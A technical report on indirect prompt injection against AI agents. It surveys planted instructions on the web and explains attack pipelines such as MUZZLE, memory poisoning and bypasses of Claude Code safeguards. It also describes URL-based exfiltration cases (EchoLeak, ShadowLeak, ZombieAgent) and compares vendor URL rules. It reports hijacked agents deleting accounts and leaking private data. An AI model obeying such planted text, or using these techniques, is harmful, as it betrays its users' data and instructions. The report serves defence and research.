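A user who adds a feed to an agent agrees to receive text that nobody has written yet, rather than choosing a single page for the agent to read. An agent that polls 40 feeds every hour makes 960 requests a day, usually with nobody watching. A feed that was harmless when the user added it can start delivering malicious text if an attacker breaks into the site, buys its expired domain or gets a guest article published there.

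Khodayari and colleagues found instructions on web pages and checked archived copies from a year earlier, where these existed. Of the pages with such a copy, 66% already contained an instruction then. Checking a source before adding it is therefore worthwhile, but it can't protect against later changes, so the tool has to treat every new item as untrusted.

Polling also gives an attacker repeated attempts. Feed readers recognise old items by an identifier that the publisher chooses, and a publisher who changes the identifier can deliver the same text again. Suppose an instruction works on 1% of readings and the feed delivers it every hour for a week, which makes 168 readings. If each reading is independent, the chance of at least one success is

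1 − 0.99¹⁶⁸ ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model that refuses a text once will often refuse it again. A tool can reduce the number of attempts by comparing the text of items as well as their identifiers, and by limiting how many new items it accepts from each feed per day. Reading each item in a fresh conversation prevents a hostile item from affecting how the agent reads the others.

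Each feed item can contain several more URLs, including a link to the full article, pictures in the description and an attachment such as a podcast episode. Some feed readers fetch the full article automatically, so a feed on the public web could send them to an internal address. Each of these URLs needs the full address check. The feed's own URL needs it at every poll, because its domain may now resolve to a different address. Attachments also need the usual type and size checks.

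Feed descriptions need one more decoding step because publishers often encode the HTML they put inside the XML, writing "&amp;lt;" in place of "<". If a sanitiser runs before the tool decodes the description, it finds no tags and removes nothing.

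## When agents follow instructions in fetched content

A tool may check a page's address, size and format before the page enters the context window, but these checks don't cover what the text means. A page that passes them can still contain instructions for the agent, and the model may follow those instructions.

### Why a model may obey a page

A language model writes one token at a time, basing each token on everything in its context window. Developers train it on many requests followed by good responses, which gives it a general tendency to do what text asks. They can then add examples in which the request appears in a fetched document, and reward the model for continuing with the user's task. The model learns a habit of ignoring such requests, but it has no built-in list of who may give instructions, so it may still follow one in an unfamiliar wording, language or layout.

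An attacker can also forge the labels that mark a passage as a web page. The standard attacks used for comparison in *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) include one that imitates the end of the fetched document and the start of a system instruction. The surrounding program can delete the exact markers from a page, but an attacker can still imitate them in ordinary words.

A model can't ignore every instruction on a page. Someone who asks an agent to install a program by following the program's manual wants the agent to run the commands in it. "Run this command first" in a manual may be a necessary step or an attack, and the model has to infer which from the user's request and its general knowledge.

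Attackers make malicious instructions look like part of the agent's job. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, hesitated at forum text containing a direct request for the user's login details. When the attackers instead presented a fake login page as a verification step that the task required, an agent running on GPT-4o entered the details in four of five runs.

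### From reading to harm

An injected instruction can lead to four kinds of result, which differ in what the attacker needs.

| Result | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A changed answer | The model lets the text influence what it writes | A summary recommends the attacker's product |
| Another fetch | A fetch tool that accepts an address from the page | The agent loads a longer set of instructions, or sends data out in the URL |
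| Another tool call | A tool with enough permissions, correct arguments and often many steps in the right order | The agent gives a stranger access to the user's code |
| An entry in memory | A program that saves what the agent reads, and a later conversation that loads it | A false note on how to solve a problem |

Fetched instructions that only change the agent's answer are probably the hardest to notice, because the user may have no reason to doubt the text. The agent needs no additional tool to follow them, so limiting its permissions doesn't help.

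In all four cases, the instruction must first reach the model. It may disappear when the tool converts or shortens the page, or the agent may never open the part that contains it. Syros and colleagues had little success with new posts on a busy forum, because other posts soon pushed them out of the agent's view. Replies under existing posts worked much better, and any registered user could write one.

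### What the instructions on the web ask for

Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 11,722 pages belonging to 2,042 hosts (websites or servers). Their web crawl found 9,676 of these pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about one in 124,000. The other pages came from targeted searches for suspicious phrases, so they don't help to estimate how common such instructions are.

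| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Get an automated visitor to reveal itself | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 |

*Some instructions have more than one aim.*

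The most common template, with 3,504 cases, is an instruction for the model to return random numbers. The main targets were programs that collect data without permission. Some job sites and forums, for example, ask any AI that fills in a form to include a certain phrase. An agent that visits the same page for a legitimate reason also reads the instruction and may give the user a spoiled summary.

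About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display, and 54 templates account for 95% of all the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that developers can achieve a lot by defending against these templates first. That would take little effort, but so few templates account for so much partly because the search looked for known phrases and could find only familiar kinds of instruction. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that 99% of the instructions found try to replace the model's task outright. The search could also have missed instructions in other languages or in images.

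Google published its own scan of crawled pages in April 2026. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but did not estimate what share of the web contains them. Two points in time are too few to establish a trend, but at that pace the number would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0).

### How often models obeyed

To test whether such instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 different ones, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials, and checked every response by hand. They counted an injection as successful if the model followed it instead of writing the summary.

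| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | No usable output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate, 8%, applies only to plain text read by small models, those with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). The plain-text rate that is comparable with the 0.2% to 1.1% for the other forms is 3.9%. Using 8% instead would exaggerate the effect of the format.

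Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to structure. HTML shows that a sentence sits in a comment or a hidden element, and plain text doesn't. The failed trials offer another explanation, because long HTML pages overflowed some context windows and a model that produces nothing can't obey. But this explains little of the gap. Without the failed trials, the rate for HTML would rise only to

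1.1% ÷ (1 − 0.203) ≈ 1.4%,

and the rate for full responses to about 0.3%. Snapshots seldom failed and also had a low rate, which fits the explanation based on structure. However, a snapshot may leave out some hidden text altogether, in which case the model had nothing to obey.

In six trials, a model pointed out the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

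These trials cover only the first row of the table of harms. The models had no tools, so the results don't show how many would have fetched a page or deleted a file.

### What a targeted attacker can do

Most of these instructions were aimed at any AI that might visit. Their writers didn't know the user's task or the agent's tools, and many asked for something useless to a thief. A targeted attacker can install a copy of the agent, watch it do a typical task and rewrite the text until it works. The low success rate of common injections is therefore weak evidence of how often such an attacker would succeed.

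MUZZLE, the system that Syros and colleagues built, automates this process with several cooperating models:

1. It runs the agent on a harmless task and records what the agent reads and does.
2. It ranks the places on those pages where an attacker could add text.
3. It puts a placeholder in the best place, runs the agent again and records what surrounds the placeholder in the context window.
4. It writes an instruction for that position and revises it until the agent's model departs from its task.
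5. It runs the agent once more with the instruction in place. If the attack fails, it tries another wording or another place.

The attacker needs to see the traffic between the agent and its model, but only on their own copy. Planting the finished text requires only an ordinary user account. One successful search took about 15 minutes.

Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE on four web applications in a closed environment: a code repository, a forum, a marketplace and a database. The 44 attacks they report are successful runs, out of 100 across all combinations of sites, aims, models and agents. An attack counted as complete only if the agent achieved the attacker's aim, such as deleting an account or changing its email address.

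In the main series of 55 runs, an agent using GPT-4o started pursuing the attacker's goal 43 times but achieved it only 18 times. Sometimes it returned to the user's task halfway through. Attempts to make it send repository data to an outsider never succeeded, apparently because it couldn't get through a long form. In one run where the attack succeeded, an agent that was supposed to answer questions about code logged in to an unrelated forum with the user's stored password and deleted the user's account.

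The researchers also compared MUZZLE's texts with the fixed template of an earlier benchmark, WASP, in ten runs on each of three sites. The template succeeded in 20% of runs and MUZZLE's texts in 86.7%. The researchers chose aims for which they already had a working attack, so the 86.7% measures how reliably a known attack works again, not how easily an attacker can find one.

A smaller test isolated the effect of the wording by keeping the text in the place MUZZLE had selected. A plain instruction and the WASP template both failed in all five runs. The tailored text succeeded in two of five, even though MUZZLE received no feedback from failed attempts.

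None of the agents had dedicated defences against injection, and their models are old, so these rates probably overstate the danger to a current, protected product. But MUZZLE generated its attacks with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and attackers today can also use much better models.

Filters would not have solved the problem. Syros and colleagues later ran nine detection models on the recorded pages. The one that caught the most attacks (89.5%) also flagged 98.2% of the clean pages, which makes it useless in practice. The next best caught 32.2% of attacks and flagged 5.5% of clean pages.

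### Testing an agent on approved sites

Some companies allow their agents to visit only approved sites, where a tester can't put up hostile pages. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gets round this by changing approved pages on their way to the agent. The test is realistic because outsiders can often write on approved sites, for example in comments. The tool contains 820 attack texts from six published collections. A tester can hide each text in any of three ways and at any of six places in the page, which gives 14,760 combinations. If an instruction makes the agent contact a separate server, that server records the request.

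Chen, Toyoda and their colleagues report no success rates, so IPI-proxy is so far only a testing tool. Its attack texts are fixed and public, so model developers may have trained on them, and an agent that resists them all could still fail against an attacker who adapts the wording. The server also doesn't detect attacks that only change the agent's answer.

### How attempts add up

A success rate means little without the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports both for a test that Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against the Opus 5 model, with a success rate of 0.00%. Claude Code was in Auto Mode, in which a classifier replaces the user's approval of risky actions. An Anthropic employee credited three layers of defence: the model's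 training, probes that examine the input, and a classifier that judges intent.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the attempts were all independent, the rate for scenarios of this kind would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. Ten runs of the same scenario are likely to end the same way, though, and counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises the limit to about 4%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the scenarios didn't include.

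Repeated attempts can make even an attack with a low success rate likely to succeed, as with the hostile feed. An attack that works on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The chance may be much lower in practice because real attempts may not be independent. For example, if a certain text works half the time on 2% of agents and never on the other 98%, the average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen agent have only about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once.

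An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. Syros and colleagues used MUZZLE to try to make an agent on the marketplace delete a table in a separate database. None of the five runs produced a complete attack in the first two rounds, but two had succeeded by the sixth.

Whether the attempts are independent matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which agent obeys a page's instructions. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 1% chance of obeying, the expected number of successes is 100 either way.

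### Instructions that stay in memory

An injected instruction normally disappears when the conversation ends, but it can last longer if the agent has a memory, meaning that a program saves notes and loads them into later conversations. Yang and colleagues give the example of a support agent that reads a troubleshooting page and saves a note on what worked. If the note includes the attacker's text, the agent may load it days later while helping someone else and send part of that person's support ticket to an outside address.

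The researchers tested two kinds of agent memory with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The first kind keeps only the most recent text, so new text would normally push an instruction out. The attack prevented this by making the agent reread the instruction on the attacker's page in every round. The instruction stayed in memory throughout the test, which included 20 unrelated tasks. This method depends on the page staying available, so blocking its address should stop the rereading.

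The second kind stores entries in a database and loads those that most resemble the current request. The attackers surrounded copies of the instruction with sentences on many common subjects, so that some copy would match almost any request. About 23 of 50 loaded entries contained the instruction.

How often an agent later obeys an attacker's command depends heavily on what its memory program saves. When the program stored text word for word, the agent carried out the command in about 77% of later rounds. The rate fell to about 12% when a model first turned the experience into a written reflection, and to between 3% and 15% with short lessons. Summarising removes much of the attacker's text along with other clutter, but it involves no check on where the remaining text came from.

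The database tests made infection easy by starting with 300 tasks designed to lead the agent to the attacker's page. Few real attackers would get so many visits. Yang and colleagues also describe infections from a single visit, but only in case studies without success rates.

Three defences in the prompt barely helped, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. One repeated the user's task after the page, another warned that someone might try to change the task, and the third put symbols around the page and told the model never to obey anything between them. The third was not a fair test of the defence, because the symbols enclosed the current page but not the loaded memory, which by then contained the instruction. Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each memory entry came from and checking any tool call that a loaded entry has influenced.

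### A page that needed no instruction

Rehberger's attack on Claude Code in August 2026 shows that a website can harm an agent's user without giving the agent orders. He calls it indirect prompt injection, using the term more broadly than this report does. *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code*, in the Russian magazine Xakep (2026), describes how a user asked for a summary of a site that looked like an archive on the history of linguistic theory. The server returned an error to the fetch tool and gave no instruction to use another tool.

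Claude decided by itself to try a command-line program, which led it to a compressed archive. It downloaded and unpacked the archive, then rightly refused to run an unknown program inside, as Rehberger had expected. Claude instead wrote its own script to decode the documents, and the script loaded one of the attacker's files in place of a standard component of the programming language. The attacker's code then ran on the user's computer while the decoding continued normally.

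Each of Claude's choices was a reasonable way to finish the user's task. A filter that looks for commands addressed to an AI would have flagged little, and a classifier that judges one action at a time would have assessed the download, the unpacking and the short script separately. If the 72 scenarios relied mainly on planted instructions, this could explain why the attack usually worked even though the commissioned test had found no successful attacks.

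Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic said the behaviour was working as designed. According to Rehberger, the company described Auto Mode as a convenience, not a full security barrier, and said it offered no guarantee against attacks made up of harmless-looking steps. That is a fair description of a classifier, but Anthropic had made Auto Mode the default only weeks earlier, and many users probably expect more protection from a default.

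Going back to manual approval might not have stopped the attack. Punto Informatico's *Auto mode di Claude Code* reports that Anthropic found users approve 97% of permission requests. In tests by Anthropic and outside firms, Auto Mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. Rehberger recommends running the agent in an isolated environment with restricted network access, which would limit the damage however the attacker's code started running.

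### Whether more capable models obey more

The trials by Khodayari and colleagues don't support the idea that more capable models follow injected instructions more readily, though one might expect this because training makes models better at following instructions.

| Models | Trials | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8 billion parameters | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
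| Medium, 8 to 70 billion | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large, 70 billion or more | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed, size not public | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The small models followed injected instructions most often and detected them least often. Above that size there is no clear order, and the difference between medium and large models is based on only 12 and 14 cases. The TicketOracle tests of internal addresses showed a similar pattern, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt while the older Llama 3.3 complied with most. Recent models have probably had more training against injections, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of capability from that of training.

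Capability may matter more after a model has accepted an instruction. In the forum tests by Syros and colleagues, GPT-4o started pursuing the attacker's goal in 12 of 15 runs but completed it in only 7, because it often changed course partway. The later GPT-4.1 started pursuing the goal in 10 runs and completed it in all 10. Fifteen runs are too few to generalise from, but a model needs the same skills to complete a long attack as it does for any other long task.

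The design of the agent can have a similar effect. On the code repository, an agent with a single model completed 3 of 15 attacks, while an agent that used one model to plan and another to operate the browser completed 7. The planning model received only a report of whether each step had succeeded, so it couldn't detect that the second model was following the attacker's instructions.

The attack on Claude Code depended on the agent being capable enough to find another way to download the page, recognise an unsafe program and write a working decoder. A weaker model might have stopped at the first error message and told the user that the page was unavailable.

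## Private data sent out inside a URL

A fetch tool that only reads pages can still leak private data, because every request sends a URL to a server that an attacker may own.

### What the server receives

The following URL is made up.

```
https://shop.example/find/shoes?size=42&for=Maria#reviews
```

The browser or fetch tool uses the host name, shop.example, to find the server. It then sends the path (/find/shoes) and the query (size=42&for=Maria), but not the part after the hash sign. Web servers commonly log the path and query, so an attacker who owns the server can read them there. HTTPS doesn't prevent this, because it encrypts the request only in transit and the attacker's server decrypts it. The server can log the request even if the page doesn't exist and it returns an error.

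OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that users may never notice such a request, for example when an agent loads an image in the background. Images can leak data even if the agent has no fetch tool. Many chat applications display answers written in Markdown, which can include an image by its URL. If an injected instruction gets the model to write an image URL that contains private data, the user's browser sends that data to the attacker's server when it displays the answer. The server can return a single transparent pixel, so the user sees nothing wrong.

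A fetch tool sends its request from the machine that runs it. *Takedown* (2025) examined the fetch tools of several coding agents and found one agent whose tool fetched URLs without requiring the user's approval. By default, that agent's context window contained information about the system and the project, and the contents of open files. An attacker who got an instruction into the window could have made the agent send out any of this.

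### Attacks and fixes since 2023

Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images that May, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI added its first protection, url_safe, in December. The ChatGPT website checked with OpenAI's servers that an image's address was safe before displaying the image. Willison (2023) called this "half-baked" in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, and the iOS app didn't have the check yet. Rehberger reported several bypasses in October 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. Tenable found another, which relied on url_safe always allowing links to bing.com.

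In mid-2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and email. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* explains how it worked. Copilot removed suspicious links from its answers, but it missed a variant of Markdown that defines the address separately from the link. The browser was also restricted to loading images from approved domains, so the researchers used a Microsoft Teams link-preview service, which would fetch a URL given to it. The browser contacted microsoft.com, and Microsoft's server passed the data on without the victim having to click anything.

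ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that the security company Radware reported to OpenAI in June 2025. The attack began with an email to the victim titled "Restructuring Package – Action Items", which contained instructions in white text. When the user asked for a summary of the day's emails, the agent looked up the employee's name and address and sent them to the attacker's server inside a URL. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, the request came from OpenAI's cloud, so the victim's company had no trace of it in its network records. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August, and Radware knew of no real attacks that used it.

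Researchers at Varonis found the next two, both in Copilot. Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307) affected the personal version and started with a link that filled in the user's prompt. Copilot checked its first outgoing request for private data but not its second, so the attackers told it to do everything twice. According to trackr.live, the attackers' server could then reply with further instructions based on the data it had already received.

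SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, affected the business version of Copilot. The Next Web reports that one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could expose emails, calendar entries and files. An instruction in the link made Copilot respond with an HTML image tag. The browser loaded the image while Copilot was still writing its answer, before the code that would have made the tag harmless had run. The image address pointed to Bing's "Search by Image" service, which then fetched the attacker's URL. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, according to Varonis's account on the Cloud Security Alliance website.

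In all three Copilot attacks, Microsoft's existing protections against this kind of leak failed because they covered only some ways of writing a link, only the first request, or only the finished answer.

### Why a list of trusted domains isn't enough

A developer might respond by letting the agent contact only domains on a list of well-known ones. This blocks the simplest attack, in which the data goes straight to a server the attacker has just set up, but data can still leave through a domain on the list.

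Some trusted sites have open redirects, which forward visitors to any address given in the URL. A URL can then begin with the trusted domain but also contain the attacker's address and the stolen data. If the tool checks only the first domain and follows the redirect, the data reaches the attacker. Anthropic had an open redirect on claude.com, and Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes how researchers used it in a chain of three flaws to get past security controls. Checking the domain again at each redirect closes this route. It doesn't help with services like Bing's image search, which fetch the attacker's URL themselves, so the agent's tool never receives a redirect to check.

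Some trusted sites store whatever a visitor sends them. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, allows connections only to listed domains by default, and Anthropic's own API is on the list. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack in which the company Prompt Armor supplied its own API key and had the agent upload files to the company's account. Rehberger had demonstrated the same route from Claude's code environment in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. A simple fetch tool can't upload files as these attacks did, but it has the same problem if a listed domain rents out space to customers. A company that allows the shared address of a cloud storage service also allows an attacker's folder there. trackr.live therefore recommends allowing a specific folder or account that the company owns.

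Look-alike domains cause a different problem. Unicode contains letters from different alphabets that look identical. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of "аmazon.com" with a Cyrillic "а", which is a different domain from amazon.com. A correct allowlist that compares names character by character will reject the look-alike. But a developer may paste the wrong name into the list, two parts of a program may convert Unicode differently, and a user who has to approve a request will see a familiar name. A blocklist is weaker because the look-alike isn't on it. Anthropic advises using only ASCII names in these lists where possible. An approval window can also show the encoded form that the domain name system uses for such names, which begins with "xn--" and is hard to mistake for amazon.com.

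Trusted domains also make leaks harder to find in network records. A security team might search for long strings of random-looking characters and skip requests to approved hosts. That search would have missed SearchLeak, because its requests went to bing.com and contained readable text with underscores in place of spaces. trackr.live suggests decoding any URL found inside another URL and checking the result for private data. Logging complete URLs is also risky, because the logs then contain the same secrets the attacker was after and need similar protection.

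### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but rejected it, partly because a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one and partly because people visit too many sites for a short list to cover. Frequent warnings would also train users to click through them. OpenAI's current rule, Safe Url, applies to the exact URL, not just the domain.

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that discovers public pages by following links, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to fetch a URL automatically, the system checks whether the crawler has recorded that same URL. If so, the agent can open the URL. If not, the system tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

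The rule depends on the crawler's independence. A URL that was already on the public web before a user's conversation with ChatGPT can't have been written to contain data from it. The rule also handles most open redirects without recognising them, because a redirect link with newly inserted data is a new URL. OpenAI claims only that the rule stops an agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself. A page that passes the check may still contain false information or hostile instructions.

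Exact matching also flags many harmless links. An article published ten minutes ago may not be in the index yet, a private link to a shared document shouldn't be there, and a search page for an unusual combination of dates and cities probably won't be. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats a URL as safe for the rest of the chat if the user types it in, which solves the problem for links the user already has. For the others, the user gets a warning, and OpenAI's argument about too many warnings applies here too. An attacker can also write a page that gives a convincing reason to click. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, or manipulating people.

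### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's fetch tool accepts only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the traditional Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, lists three permitted sources:

- messages from the user
- results from client tools, which are tools that the developer's own program runs
- results from earlier web searches and web fetches

The tool refuses to fetch a URL that Claude wrote itself or one that appears only in the developer's standing instructions. If a page persuades Claude to add the user's address to a link, the tool still refuses the new link. It also refuses URLs that seem to contain a password or API key, unless the key appears in the standing instructions or in the text of a user message.

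Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, considered the ban on URLs that Claude constructs itself the most useful part of the rule, but noticed a gap in the first two sources of permitted URLs, user messages and client tool results. Developers often paste outside text into the user message, and client tools can return outside text too. For example, a customer service program may put a stranger's email in the user message, which makes every link in that email a permitted URL.

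Tools can also return text that Claude wrote. For example, if a developer offers a tool that runs Python code, Claude can write a program that prints a URL containing a customer's address. The URL comes back as a tool result, and the fetch tool accepts it by default. Anthropic describes this case in the documentation and offers a setting, url_sources, that lets developers exclude any of the three sources or particular tools.

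*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes how Paul used links on fetched pages to steal Claude's stored memories. He first asked Claude's chat application to visit his site with his name added to the URL, but the tool refused. He then built a homepage with one link for each letter. Each linked page had 27 more links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, and the server created each page when Claude requested it. Claude spelled out "ayush-paul" in ten fetches by following these links, without writing any URLs itself. To get other users' data, Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop's, with a security check that asked AI assistants to identify their user.

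Anthropic closed this route by stopping the tool from following links it found in fetched pages, as Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports. The fix seems to apply only to the chat application, because the API documentation from November 2026 still lists earlier fetches as a permitted source by default. Developers who use the API can exclude them, and client tools as well, with these settings:

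```json
"url_sources": {
  "client_tool_results": { "type": "none" },
  "server_tool_results": {
    "type": "except",
    "tools": [{ "type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_fetch" }]
  }
}
```

Claude can then fetch only URLs from user messages and web searches. It can no longer follow links from one chapter of a manual to the next unless the user or a search supplies each address. The setting for user messages is either on or off, so it can't separate what the user typed from an email that the program pasted into the message.

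The next table applies the two rules as published to some typical requests. For Anthropic it assumes the API's default settings.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's address with the user's name added by the model | Warning or refusal | Refused |
| A well-known page whose address the model remembers from training | Fetched | Refused |
| A brand-new article linked from a page the agent has just read | Warning or refusal | Fetched |
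| One of 36 links on a page the attacker put up today | Warning or refusal | Fetched |
| One of 36 old public pages on the attacker's blog, not mentioned in the conversation | Fetched | Refused |

OpenAI's rule makes it harder for an attacker to create URLs for one particular attack. Under Anthropic's rule, an attacker can create as many URLs as they like if the agent reads their page, but the model can't use a URL from anywhere else. Under either rule, some kinds of link can still cause the leak in the last two rows.

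### How much a choice of links reveals

An agent can leak data without putting any in a URL. If a page has two links, and an injected instruction tells the agent to open the first for customers over 60 and the second for everyone else, the attacker can tell from the server log whether the customer is over 60. A choice among n equally likely links conveys log₂(n) bits, so a choice between two conveys one bit.

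With 36 links, one for each letter and digit, each visit conveys log₂(36) ≈ 5.17 bits. A random 20-character key made of the same characters contains 20 × 5.17 ≈ 103 bits, so the agent needs 20 visits to send it. With 4,096 links, each visit conveys 12 bits, so the agent needs nine visits (103 ÷ 12 ≈ 8.6).

| Secret | Bits | Visits with 36 links | Visits with 4,096 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 3 | 2 |
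| Six-digit login code | 19.9 | 4 | 2 |
| Random ten-digit number | 33.2 | 7 | 3 |
| Random 20-character key | 103.4 | 20 | 9 |

To reach these minimums, the model would have to convert the key into a different number system, and it might make mistakes. An attacker can avoid the arithmetic by using one link for each possible pair of characters. This takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 links and sends the key in ten visits.

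Radware used the simplest version in ZombieAgent, a successor to ShadowLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that, after ShadowLeak, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to open URLs only exactly as provided. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that contained a complete URL for every letter and digit and one for the space. ChatGPT found the private data in the user's inbox and spelled it out by opening the matching URLs in order, which the new rule allowed because ChatGPT didn't change any of them.

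Radware reported the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now restricts links from emails, but a link can qualify by appearing in a well-known public index. This blocks URLs that an attacker has just invented for an email, but not old ones that are already indexed. Rehberger notes that anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably has 36 indexed pages already, and that an attacker could use thousands. He adds that OpenAI's paper on the rule acknowledges this bypass.

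Limiting the number of fetches reduces the leak. If the attacker has 4,096 links, each fetch can reveal 12 bits, so an agent allowed five fetches can leak at most 60 bits, apart from a little information in the timing. That would leave about 12 trillion possible values for the 20-character key, but it is more than enough to reveal any of the other secrets in the table. The maximum also rises with the number of links. With about a million links, each fetch can reveal 20 bits, and five can reveal 100.

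Anthropic's max_uses limit applies to each turn, which is roughly the work Claude does in response to one user message, so a limit of five still allows 50 fetches in a ten-turn conversation. The limit also has an exception for some fetches that Claude makes from its own code when a turn continues over several requests.

Anthropic's rule requires every URL to appear in the conversation, so a large set of links uses many tokens. At 40 characters each, 4,096 links take up about 164 kB, or 41,000 tokens by Anthropic's estimate. A limit on page length would cut off most of them. Paul's site avoided this problem by using 27 short links per page, but it needed one fetch per character.

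Choosing among links is a slow way to send data. If a client tool can return URLs that Claude wrote, a single fetch can send a URL of up to 250 characters. If the attacker's address takes up 20 characters and each of the other 230 holds six bits, one fetch sends 1,380 bits, as much as 115 choices among 4,096 links. Developers should therefore first prevent client tools from returning URLs that Claude wrote.

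### Caching and repeat visits

Rehberger proposes two ways to make the remaining leak harder. The tool could cache each page for a few minutes, or it could refuse to open a URL twice in one session. Either way, the attacker's server would receive each request only once, so the simplest form of the attack would miss repeated characters, such as the second "a" in a name. It would also miss characters in almost every random 20-character key, because the chance that 20 random characters from a set of 36 are all different is about 0.13%.

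Requests don't always arrive in the order the agent sends them, so Radware had already given each character a separate URL for every position, such as a0 for an "a" in first place and a1 for an "a" in second. This also means the agent never has to open the same URL twice. A 20-character key requires 20 × 36 = 720 URLs instead of 36. Under OpenAI's rule, all 720 would have to be in the index, which is more work for the attacker but probably not much of an obstacle for someone with a large site.

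Keeping short-lived copies of pages and refusing repeat visits are both still worthwhile when they cause little disruption. A short-lived copy saves time, and for a manual or a news article it rarely matters if the copy is slightly out of date. Refusing repeat visits causes more trouble, for example when a user asks the agent to check every few minutes whether a service is working again.

OpenAI offers a much stricter form of caching to people at unusually high risk. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker can therefore learn nothing from which pages ChatGPT opens, however many URLs are in the index. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that a stored page can still contain an injection that changes the answer. The mode also turns off deep research and agent mode, and OpenAI says that some risk may remain through connected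 apps, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. Few people would accept these restrictions for everyday use, but they make more sense for a journalist who keeps a source's name in their ChatGPT account.

### Applying the rule in every product

Finally, Rehberger worries that a company may forget to use a good rule. OpenAI's early check was missing from its macOS and iOS apps, and he doubts that every developer there knows about the new one. Any feature that loads an image, previews a link or opens a page needs the check, but its developers may not think of it as a web tool.

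People who build on a company's API can't assume they get the same protection as in its app. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether injected instructions could get models with tools to leak a secret. ChatGPT never leaked the secret in 48 valid trials, but the same attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against the model when the researchers used it through the API. They couldn't see inside the product, so they don't say which part made the difference.

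Another defense tested on the API model was a confidentiality policy in the prompt. A policy that forbade revealing the secret "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9% to zero. When the policy listed specific forbidden actions without that phrase, the rate was 48.8%. A developer could easily replace the phrase with such a list while trying to make the policy more precise. A URL check in ordinary code doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt, though it protects only the requests that pass through it.

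## Link previews as a way in and a way out

When someone pastes a link into a chat, the messaging app often requests the page before anyone clicks, and an agent in the same chat may request it too. Either request can bypass the agent's fetch tool, so the checks in that tool may not apply.

### How unfurling works

Slack, a chat service for companies, turns a link into a preview roughly as follows, and other messaging apps work in a similar way.

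1. The app looks for URLs in each new message.
2. It requests the page.
3. It reads the page's title, its description and any Open Graph tags, which are lines of metadata that a site's owner writes for previews.
4. If the tags name an image, it requests the image as well.
5. It shows the results as a card under the message.
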